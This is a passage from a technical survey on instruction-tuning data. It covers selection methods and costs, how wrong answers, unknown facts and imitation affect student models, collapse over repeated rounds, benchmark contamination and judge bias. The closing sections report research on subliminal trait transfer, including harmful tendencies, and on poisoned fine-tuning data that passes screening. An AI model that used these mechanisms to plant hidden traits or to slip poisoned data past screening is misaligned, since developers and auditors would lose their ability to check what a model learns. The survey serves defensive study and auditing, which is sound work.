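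A low-rated example may have a useful question with a poor answer, or useful facts in a badly worded request. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reclaiming Low-Quality Instruction Data with Rule-Guided LLM Reconstruction*, had GPT-4o-mini rate about 300,000 examples from 0 to 5 for rarity, complexity and informativeness. They then used the low-rated ones as raw material:

1. A program groups similar examples and picks representatives.
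2. GPT-4o-mini merges the information from several examples into a new instruction and response.
3. It checks whether the new pair is clear, complete and directly answered. Each kind of failure triggers a fixed repair instruction, with at most two retries.
4. A second round of checks and repairs improves only the response.

The table gives average scores on five benchmarks. Every selection method had to choose from the low-rated examples.

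| Training data | Examples | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 46.1 | 46.5 |
| Full pool | 300,932 | 48.7 | 56.8 |
| Rated 3 to 5 | 131,247 | 50.3 | 56.0 |
| Rated 0 to 2 | 123,786 | 45.7 | 51.8 |
| Low-rated, random | 54,888 | 48.3 | 54.7 |
| Low-rated, IFD | 54,888 | 42.2 | 49.8 |
| Low-rated, DEITA | 54,888 | 44.8 | 55.8 |
| Low-rated, better of two RDS+ versions | 54,888 | 48.0 | 55.4 |
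| Low-rated, longest responses | 54,888 | 42.7 | 57.0 |
| Low-rated, repaired | 54,888 | 52.2 | 57.4 |

The repaired data had the highest average for both models, although with Llama its lead over the longest responses is too small to mean much. GPT-4o-mini's writing can't explain the whole gain, because having it rewrite examples one at a time gave averages of only 46.1 and 52.7, and merging them in a single step without checks gave 45.6 and 51.9.

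The repairs were unreliable, however. Yang and colleagues checked 30 of the new examples by hand. Only 14 met all their criteria, and 12 had answers that were unfaithful to the sources or inconsistent. They also point out that merging changed the mix of tasks and subjects, so the higher scores may not come from better individual examples.

### Removing broken examples and ranking sound ones

Two comparisons suggest that examples differ in value and that scores can identify a poor part of a pool. In the table above, the high-rated examples beat a similar number of low-rated ones by more than four points with both models, though the two groups may also differ in their mix of tasks. Diddee and Ippolito drew random samples from the examples that none of their methods had put in its top 10,000, and these samples did worse than the other sets in most evaluations.

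Ranking the good part is harder because scores of individual examples are noisy. Mirza and colleagues' score for following instructions had a correlation of 0.995 with the true results when they averaged it over each model's responses, but only 0.523 for single responses. Selection depends on the second figure. If an example's score and its true value are both normally distributed with correlation *r*, the top-scoring tenth has an average value of

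$$1.755\,r \ \text{standard deviations above the mean}$$

With *r* = 0.523, the gain is about 0.92 standard deviations. This is a large improvement in a pool where many answers are wrong, because the examples vary widely in value. If all the answers are sound, the same correlation produces a much smaller gain, which a small loss of variety can cancel. This may be why selection helped Humpback, whose candidates were mostly poor, more clearly than it helps on curated datasets.

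A filter for broken examples should use a fixed criterion, such as "the answer is wrong", and remove every example that meets it. A ranking keeps a fixed number of examples, so it rejects good ones when that number is small. IFD combines the two methods. Its cut-off at 1 is meant to remove mismatched examples, and it then ranks the rest and keeps the top tenth. A project can apply the cut-off alone and then sample at random from what remains.

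AlpaGasus complicates this advice. With a lower threshold of 4.0, the filter removed only the worst quarter of the data, and the student beat the original Alpaca on two test sets but not on the other two. Only the stricter threshold produced a clear gain. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to low-quality data that the looser filter kept. But GPT-4 judged those comparisons, so the stricter threshold may also have selected for a style GPT-4 prefers.

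### Whether selection saves money

Scoring covers the whole pool even when the selected set is small. Diddee and Ippolito estimated the cost of scoring each dataset, compared with training on all of it:

| Dataset | AlpaGasus | IFD | DEITA | Training on everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly, 15,000 examples | $3.70 | $32.07 | $9.98 | $5.20 |
| Alpaca, 52,000 | $12.66 | $111.15 | $33.80 | $15.60 |
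| FLAN, 88,000 | $21.46 | $188.20 | $57.20 | $28.60 |
| Evol-Instruct, 196,000 | $50 | $427 | $130 | $216 |

IFD always cost more than training on the full dataset, and DEITA did in three of the four cases. AlpaGasus cost less, but the student must still be trained on the selected examples. For 10,000 examples from Alpaca, that training would add about $3, which cancels the saving. These costs are for a 7-billion-parameter student. A larger student costs more to train, but a judge's ratings cost the same, and a team that trains several students on one pool pays for the scores only once.

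Ivison and colleagues found that, for the same total computation including scoring, RDS+ beat random selection only when it selected about 326,000 examples or more. For smaller sets, training on more randomly chosen examples worked better. Scoring with a model smaller than the student reduced the computation and still worked well.

A trial that uses less compute may not show which selection method to use. Diddee and Ippolito repeated their experiments with LoRA, which trains only a small number of added parameters, and found no useful correlation with the results of full fine-tuning. The reversal on Dolly between 5,000 and 10,000 examples shows that a smaller trial set can also mislead. A trial should therefore use the intended set size and training method, with several random samples for comparison.

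## Which faults reach the fine-tuned model

Even after careful screening and selection, a dataset contains faults. Some are visible in a single example, such as a wrong answer. Others are visible only across the whole set, as when thousands of acceptable stories resemble one another. A few can't be found by ordinary inspection, however many examples a reviewer reads. The student model learns some of these faults more than others.

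### Wrong answers

Student models can be fine-tuned on a surprising number of wrong answers without serious damage if the errors are scattered, even though fine-tuning raises the probability of a response's tokens whether the response is right or wrong.

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, tested this with mathematics solutions written by QwQ-32B-Preview, an open reasoning model. In each solution, the model reasons at length, trying ideas, checking them and sometimes starting again. The researchers made several corrupted versions of a set of 4,618 correct solutions, and collected the same number of solutions with wrong answers. They then trained an instruction-tuned 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on each dataset separately and averaged each resulting model's scores over four mathematics benchmarks.

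| Training data | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 56.7 |
| Correct solutions | 66.3 |
| Solutions that all reach a wrong answer | 63.1 |
| Half of the digits replaced at random | 64.2 |
| 70% of the digits replaced | 62.0 |
| All digits replaced | 2.7 |
| All reasoning steps shuffled | 56.1 |

The damage from wrong answers may be even smaller than the 3.2 points in the table, because 2.5 of those points come from a three-problem difference on AIME 2024, a benchmark with only 30 problems. The student trained on correct answers solved 12 of them, and the one trained on wrong answers solved 9. Shuffling the steps, by contrast, removed the whole benefit of training, even though every step was still there.

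Generated solutions with wrong answers can be better training data than correct human ones. In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) sampled 64 solutions to each training problem from a larger model, then picked one with the right final answer and one with a wrong answer. On competition mathematics, a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model reached 17% after training on human solutions and up to 23% after training on generated ones. The solutions with wrong answers also beat the human ones. Chandra and colleagues suggest that many of these solutions are only partly flawed, and that model-written text is closer to what the model being trained would write. Having a model paraphrase the human solutions improved the results, which supports the second explanation.

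Correct answers still matter. In Countdown, a puzzle where the player makes a target number from a few given numbers, three student models solved 16% to 21% of the test problems after training on wrong solutions and 34% to 38% after training on correct ones. They solved almost none before training, so the wrong solutions helped a lot, but only about half as much as the correct ones.

The damage also depends on whether an error spreads. Havrilla and Iyer (2024), in *Understanding the Effect of Noise in LLM Training Data*, distinguish errors added after a calculation is complete from errors that enter during it and affect the later steps. For 3 × 4 + 5, the two kinds might look like this:

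- **Added afterwards:** 3 × 4 = 13, 12 + 5 = 17
- **Carried forward:** 3 × 4 = 13, 13 + 5 = 18

Fine-tuned models were extremely robust to errors that don't carry forward, even at high levels, but struggled with lower levels of errors that do. A screen that compares final answers is therefore more useful than it seems, because it tends to catch the errors that carry forward.

Errors in the instruction seem to do even less harm. *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions* describes training on datasets in which 25% to 100% of the instructions were garbled, and suggests that this may make a model more robust to badly worded requests.

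### Why consistent errors do more harm

Training moves the student's probabilities toward the proportions in the data. Suppose 60% of the answers to one kind of question are wrong. If the errors are spread evenly over 12 wrong answers, each makes up 5% of the total, and the correct answer is still the most common at 40%. If every error is the same, that wrong answer makes up 60%, and the student will usually give it.

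The experiment with replaced digits fits this explanation. A random digit is correct a tenth of the time, so when 70% of the digits are replaced, the correct digit still appears about 37% of the time and each wrong digit 7% of the time. When every digit is random, all ten are equally common and the student has no pattern to learn.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) compares random and consistent errors in reinforcement learning, where a checker rewards the model's own answers.

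| Checker | Score after training |
|---|---|
| No errors | 85.6 |
| Accepts 20% of wrong answers at random | 84.0 |
| Accepts any answer with a relative error below 1 | 66.9 |
| Rejects correct answers that contain a certain formatting mark | 85.2 |

If the correct answer is 50, the third checker accepts anything between 0 and 100. It probably accepts far more than 20% of wrong answers, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of consistency from the effect of the number of errors. The fourth checker is also consistent but did almost no harm, because it only withheld rewards for some good answers. Rewarding bad answers is worse because the model can learn to produce them.

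Even a consistent error does harm only if the model encounters it. In another test, a checker that wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python" made little difference, because the model never wrote that word. When the checker instead wrongly accepted answers containing "Certainly", a common opening for an assistant, performance leveled off much lower.

Consistent errors in instruction data can come from a teacher model's misconception or a faulty template, and an overall error rate can hide them. If 1,000 of 50,000 examples are wrong, the rate is only 2%. But if all 1,000 belong to a task with 1,200 examples, 83% of the student's training examples for that task are wrong. Audits should therefore report errors by task and source. They need to check answers with a different model or a program, because a teacher with a fixed misconception will mark its own wrong answers as correct.

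### Confident answers without knowledge

A response can also teach the student to invent facts. If the training data answers "Why did Marie Curie turn down her second Nobel Prize?" with a plausible reason, the student learns to accept a false premise and explain it. It may then do the same on other subjects. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) describes work by Kang and colleagues in which tuned models' responses to unfamiliar questions resembled the responses to unfamiliar questions in their training data. A student trained on invented answers will probably invent its own, while one trained on responses that correct the question or admit ignorance may do that instead.

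A true answer can have the same effect if the student didn't learn the fact in pretraining, because fine-tuning then trains it to produce a specific name that it has no basis for. Gekhman and colleagues tested this with short factual questions and PaLM 2-S, a Google base model. They sampled 170 answers to each question from the untuned model and classed a fact as unknown if none was correct. They then trained the model on datasets of equal size with different proportions of unknown facts, and tested it on questions that weren't in any of them.

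The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. As it learned them, its accuracy on other questions fell, approximately according to

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u$$

where *k* and *u* are the numbers of known and unknown training examples that the model has learned, each divided by the size of the dataset. The fit has an *R*² of 0.86. Learning an unknown fact therefore did about as much harm as learning a known one did good. A similar pattern held for kinds of facts that were absent from the training data.

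The next table shows the accuracy of models trained on a single kind of fact. The best stopping point was usually after five to ten passes through the data.

| Facts in the training data | Best stopping point | After 50 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Model always knew the answer | 40.5% | 40.0% |
| Model sometimes knew it | 43.6% | 43.2% |
| Model rarely produced it | 39.2% | 35.4% |
| Model never produced it | 37.5% | 25.8% |

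After 50 passes on unknown facts, the model correctly answered only 55.8% of the questions that it had always answered correctly before tuning, compared with 95.6% at the best stopping point. Instruction tuning usually takes only a few passes, so the ordinary risk is smaller than the last column suggests. Facts that the model sometimes got wrong were better training data than the most familiar facts, because they taught it to make better use of uncertain knowledge.

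*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes another possible mechanism. After a model learns new facts, it assigns higher probability to the names in the answers even in unrelated contexts, so it may produce them where they don't belong.

A judge model can't detect which facts are unknown to the student by reading the example, because the response may be accurate and well written, and the same example can be harmless for a student that knows more. Screening for these facts requires sampling the student's answers before training. Removing the unknown facts prevented most of the damage from long training but made almost no difference when training stopped early.

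Gekhman and colleagues also tried replacing the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know". In a dataset where half the facts were unknown, this raised accuracy on the questions the model answered from 43.0% to 61.8%, but it answered only 58.7% of them. Across all questions, correct answers fell from 43% to 36% and wrong answers fell from 57% to 22%. Most users would probably prefer that, although the test used only short questions and one model.

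These findings complicate the case for writing responses from source documents. Lin and colleagues compared training data that a model had written from memory with data it had written using retrieved texts, and the student trained on the retrieval-based data was less factual. Sources make the dataset more accurate, but they can also add facts that the student doesn't know. One remedy is to include the source in the prompt, so that the student learns to use the text it is given instead of recalling facts from memory.

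### Copying the teacher's style without its ability

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested whether open models could match ChatGPT by training on its answers. They tuned models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens, mostly from ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online. In blind comparisons on 255 prompts, crowd workers rated about 70% of the tuned models' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But on tests of knowledge, factual questions and coding, the tuned models were no more accurate than the untuned ones, and sometimes less.

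In one example, a student model is asked how a reinforcement learning method improves on an older one. Its answer has the same opening, list of differences and closing summary as ChatGPT's, but the content is completely wrong. This format appears in a large share of the training examples, while any one fact appears in very few, so the format is far easier to learn.

Imitation worked much better on a narrow task. Accuracy on one factual benchmark rose sharply when Gudibande and colleagues trained models only on about 6,000 generated questions and answers in that benchmark's style. They concluded that matching ChatGPT broadly would require a better base model or an enormous imitation dataset.

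Since then, student models have learned more than style from a teacher, at least in mathematics and coding. In the main experiment by Li and colleagues, fine-tuning on 17,000 solutions from DeepSeek R1 raised the Qwen model's score on AIME 2024 from 16.7% to 56.7%, or from five problems to 17. Its score on a coding benchmark rose from 48.9% to 57.0%. A program can check the answers on both tests, so a confident tone can't produce those gains.

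The Qwen experiment doesn't refute the 2023 result, though. The Qwen model was far stronger than the 2023 student models, the data covered a limited set of tasks, and the responses included reasoning as well as answers. The experiment also didn't test whether imitation adds general knowledge.

A student model can still copy the appearance of reasoning. When Li and colleagues deleted two thirds of the reasoning steps from the training solutions, the student wrote nine times as much text as before training and used phrases such as "Wait, but" 45 times as often. Its average score was 53.5, below the 56.7 it scored before training. When they instead removed all of those phrases and kept the other steps, the student scored 63.0. The phrases were easy to learn, but they were not enough to improve the student's score and were not very important to it.

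*Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (2026) reports that after student models were trained on DeepSeek R1's output, the amount of reasoning they produced for each problem correlated less with the time people needed. The correlation was 0.53 for their base models and 0.34 after training, compared with 0.64 for R1 itself. This measures resemblance to people, not accuracy, so a student model could score better on tests and still distribute its reasoning poorly across problems.

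Comparing a student model with its base model on tests with fixed answers shows whether the student has learned the ability or only the style, which reading the data can't reveal. The tests need to include tasks outside the training data.

### Narrower output than the training data

A teacher's repetitive output makes the training data repetitive, but a student can be far more repetitive than its training data. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) gave each of four small current models five versions of a request for a story, 1,000 times per version. At least one of 11 words appeared in 88.3% of the 20,000 stories. Over half contained "lighthouse", and more than a quarter had a character called Elias.

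One of the models came from the OLMo 3 family, whose training data is public, so Hamilton and Mimno could look for the source. The table shows how often three of the words occur per million words.

| Word | Generated stories | Published novels | OLMo 3 pretraining fiction | Stories in later training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lighthouse | 3,005 | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 |
| Elias | 2,428 | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 |
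| Elara | 1,221 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 |

Only 3,053 of the 78,958 stories (less than 4%) in OLMo 3's later training data contained any of the 11 words. The share was 3.0% in the instruction-tuning data, 8.0% in the preference data and 10.9% in the reinforcement learning data. Hamilton and Mimno speculate that training steers the model away from the fan fiction and adult content in many of the other stories, which leaves the lighthouse as a safe choice.

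They didn't train a model without those stories, so the cause is uncertain. The 4% figure may also understate the influence of those stories. Many of the training stories are about existing characters, presumably because the requests named them. The prompt "Write a story" names no characters, so its closest matches are the few generic stories, where the 11 words are more common.

The problem is visible only in the fine-tuned model's output. No screen would reject a competent story about a lighthouse keeper, and a count of words across the dataset would have shown nothing alarming. To find the problem, a team can sample several hundred responses to each of a few open-ended requests before and after tuning, then look for words that have become much more common.

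### Decline over repeated rounds

Some pipelines use the tuned model to write the next round of data. Common kinds of text then tend to become more common and rare ones can disappear, which is called model collapse. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies how this affects instruction tuning.

The researchers started with human-made data. In each of five rounds, the current model wrote new instructions, GPT-5-mini supplied or checked the answers, and they added the results to the existing data. They then tuned a fresh copy of the original model on the whole set. The scores are averages over four benchmarks of mathematics, science and general knowledge.

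| Model | Before tuning | Human data only | With Self-Instruct data | With KITE data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 71.10 | 71.92 | 71.45 | 72.86 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 59.54 | 60.70 | 60.04 | 61.52 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 46.32 | 47.48 | 46.70 | 48.44 |
| Llama 3 8B | 43.45 | 44.55 | 43.90 | 45.23 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 57.22 | 58.45 | 57.56 | 59.19 |

All five models scored lower with five rounds of Self-Instruct data added than with the human data alone. The differences are under a point, and many of those on single benchmarks are within the margin of error, but the direction is the same for every model. No model collapsed below its starting point, which Luo and colleagues attribute to keeping the human data in every round.

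The average score also doesn't show changes in individual skills. On grade-school mathematics, Llama 3 8B improved at skills it was already fairly good at, such as problems about money, and got worse at weak ones, such as algebra and scheduling. Without guidance, a model mostly writes tasks it can already do, so each round adds practice in the skills the student least needs to practice. The skill scores are estimates, because a language model assigned the skills to the questions.

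KITE, the researchers' own method, estimates which skills the model lacks and asks for questions about those. It also makes less likely tokens more common while the model writes. If a token has probability *q* and is the *r*-th most likely, its new probability is proportional to

$$q\,r^{\alpha}$$

With *α* = 1, probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1% become about 81%, 16% and 3%. Finally, KITE selects questions on which the model's sampled answers disagree moderately. Removing the list of weak skills lowered the average for Llama 3 8B from 45.2 to 43.2, slightly below the untuned model's. Removing the change to the probabilities lowered it only to 44.9.

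Repeated training doesn't necessarily strengthen a model's other habits. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave models one of seven traits, such as flattery or superstitious optimism, then trained each generation on the previous one's output. With ordinary fine-tuning, the trait usually persisted or faded. When the models wrote free-form documents instead of chat responses, the trait became much stronger in only 12 of 270 trials. A small change in the data could reverse the result. In one setup, superstitious optimism grew when the first dataset had 24 examples but almost vanished when it had 26.

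The exception was preference training that rewarded the model's latest outputs and continued from the previous generation of the model. This training reliably strengthened some traits, but restarting from the original model mostly prevented that. These findings and Luo and colleagues' results suggest keeping the human data and restarting from the original model in each round.

### Reworded test questions

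A generated dataset can contain a benchmark's questions in different words. They may come from seed queries that users copied from a test, or from a teacher that saw the test in its own training. Suppose a benchmark has the first question below and the training data has the second:

- A train travels 180 km in 3 hours. What is its average speed?
- Mia drives for three hours and covers 180 km. How fast does she go on average?

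If the student remembers the answer to the second question, its answer to the first says little about its ability. If its true accuracy is *a*, and it correctly answers every question in the leaked share *c*, its measured score is

$$a + c\,(1 - a)$$

If a model's true accuracy is 60% and it answers every leaked question correctly, leaking a tenth of the questions raises its score to 64%. That four-point increase is as large as many of the gains that papers on training data report.

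Filters based on shared words will often miss such pairs. Gudibande and colleagues removed test prompts with a word-overlap score above 20% against any training example, which is fairly strict, but a thorough rewording or a translation can still pass. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) mentions research on cross-language contamination that can evade the usual detection methods.

A better check uses embeddings to find the nearest training examples for each test question, then asks a judge model whether knowing one answer would reveal the other. The team can then report the score with and without the flagged questions. A test written after the dataset was finished avoids the problem for that dataset.

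### Judges that favor related students

Preference leakage occurs when a judge model overrates a student model because it learned from a teacher related to the judge. The student picks up the teacher's style, and the judge scores that style higher. This differs from a judge favoring its own answers, since the student is a separate model.

To measure it, Li and colleagues took 30,000 prompts and had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each write a full set of responses. They trained copies of two base models on each set, then had the three teachers judge the students against one another. If *W*ᵢⱼ is the win rate of teacher *i*'s student according to judge *j*, the preference leakage score for a pair of models is

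$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{W_{ii} - A_{ij}}{A_{ij}} + \frac{W_{jj} - A_{ji}}{A_{ji}}\right), \qquad A_{ij} = \frac{W_{ii} + W_{ij}}{2}$$

For example, if each judge gives its own student a win rate of 60% and the other judge gives that student 40%, the score is 20%.

| Teachers and judges | Mistral 7B students | Qwen2.5 14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama and Gemini | 16.4% | 21.9% |
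| GPT-4o and Llama | −0.1% | 1.7% |

Every large score involves Gemini. GPT-4o and Llama may have similar preferences, in which case neither would favor its own student over the other's. The measure can't detect a bias that both judges share, so a score near zero doesn't prove that a judge is unbiased.

The effect weakened as the teacher and judge became less closely related. These scores are for Mistral students with teachers and judges from the GPT and Gemini families, except that in the second row the teacher was a Mistral model trained on the judge's responses:

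| Relation between teacher and judge | Score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Teacher trained on the judge's responses | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo | 8.9% |
| Same family but an older series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.8% |

The bias grew with the share of related synthetic data, and no amount of such data was clearly safe. The judges could not reliably recognize their own students' answers, but a small classifier trained to identify which of the three students had written an answer was right 82.4% of the time. Rewriting the answers to neutralize their style reduced the bias score for GPT and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%, so style seems to explain about half the bias.

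Screening the training examples can't help in this case because nothing is wrong with them. Telling the judge to be fair didn't help either, but adjusting its verdicts with a separate set of labelled comparisons reduced a related measure of bias from 17.8 to 7.3. A simpler precaution is to use a judge from a different company and include tests with fixed answers. In many of the chat results in earlier sections, GPT-4 judged student models trained on data from OpenAI models, so those win rates may be too high.

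### Traits passed on through unrelated data

In subliminal learning, a student model acquires a trait of its teacher from data that has no apparent connection with that trait. Cloud and colleagues, who discovered the effect in 2025, told a teacher model that it loved owls and then had it continue sequences of numbers. A student trained on the numbers chose the owl as its favorite animal 48 percentage points more often than before, as Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) recount in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*. Harmful tendencies also spread through number sequences.

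Gisler and colleagues found that this can happen with paraphrases, which many instruction pipelines use. They told GPT-4.1 nano that it loved a certain animal and had it faithfully reword 1,000 sentences on other subjects, such as microscopes, several times each. A judge model discarded any paraphrase that scored 0.95 or less for faithfulness, and a program removed any that contained words related to the animal. They then trained another copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases. As a control, they trained a copy on paraphrases written without the animal prompt.

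The preference for dolphins was 19.1 points higher than in the control, and the preference for eagles 11.1 points higher. The effect was only two or three points for elephants and wolves, and not statistically significant for owls. Sentences that insulted the animal had almost the same effect. A student trained on a dolphin-loving teacher's paraphrases of attacks on dolphins still showed an 18.1-point increase in its preference for dolphins. A second judge rejected only about 2% of the accepted paraphrases, so careless filtering probably isn't the cause. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that a preference for tigers similarly transferred through a paraphrased version of Alpaca's dataset.

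The effect is most consistent when teacher and student come from the same base model. One explanation is that a preference for wolves also slightly changes which numbers a model tends to write. Training a student with the same parameters on those numbers can cause the same internal change, including the preference. In a different model, numbers and animals would be connected differently. In Self-Instruct, Humpback and InverseCoder, the teacher and student share a base model.

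Transfer doesn't always require a shared base. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes transfer between different models when the prompts cover many subjects. But Gisler and colleagues point out that the paper's filtered data still contained associations with the trait, so the students may have learned from the meaning of the text.

Subliminal learning is also fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the number experiment with open models tuned with LoRA. In one test, the share of a Qwen model's responses that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4% when the model had the same system prompt (the standing instruction at the start of a conversation) as in training. With no system prompt, the share was 12.9%. The effect weakened when LoRA had too few or too many added parameters, and disappeared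 when the researchers trained the whole model. Gisler and colleagues used OpenAI's tuning service, whose method isn't public, so it isn't clear whether their result has the same limits.

Reading or filtering the text can't reliably prevent this transfer. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, found that the gradients, the changes that the data would make to the student's parameters, correlated with the internal direction they had used to give the teacher its trait. This correlation could help with audits, but an auditor would need some idea of which trait to look for. Two easier precautions are using a teacher whose base model differs from the student's and testing the teacher for unwanted traits before it writes any data.

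The risk extends beyond harmless preferences. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso et al., October 2026) and *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* (Clarke et al., November 2026) found that harmful training data can pass screening and that adding clean data does not always dilute it. A team therefore also has to test the student's behavior after training, including on subjects the dataset never mentions.
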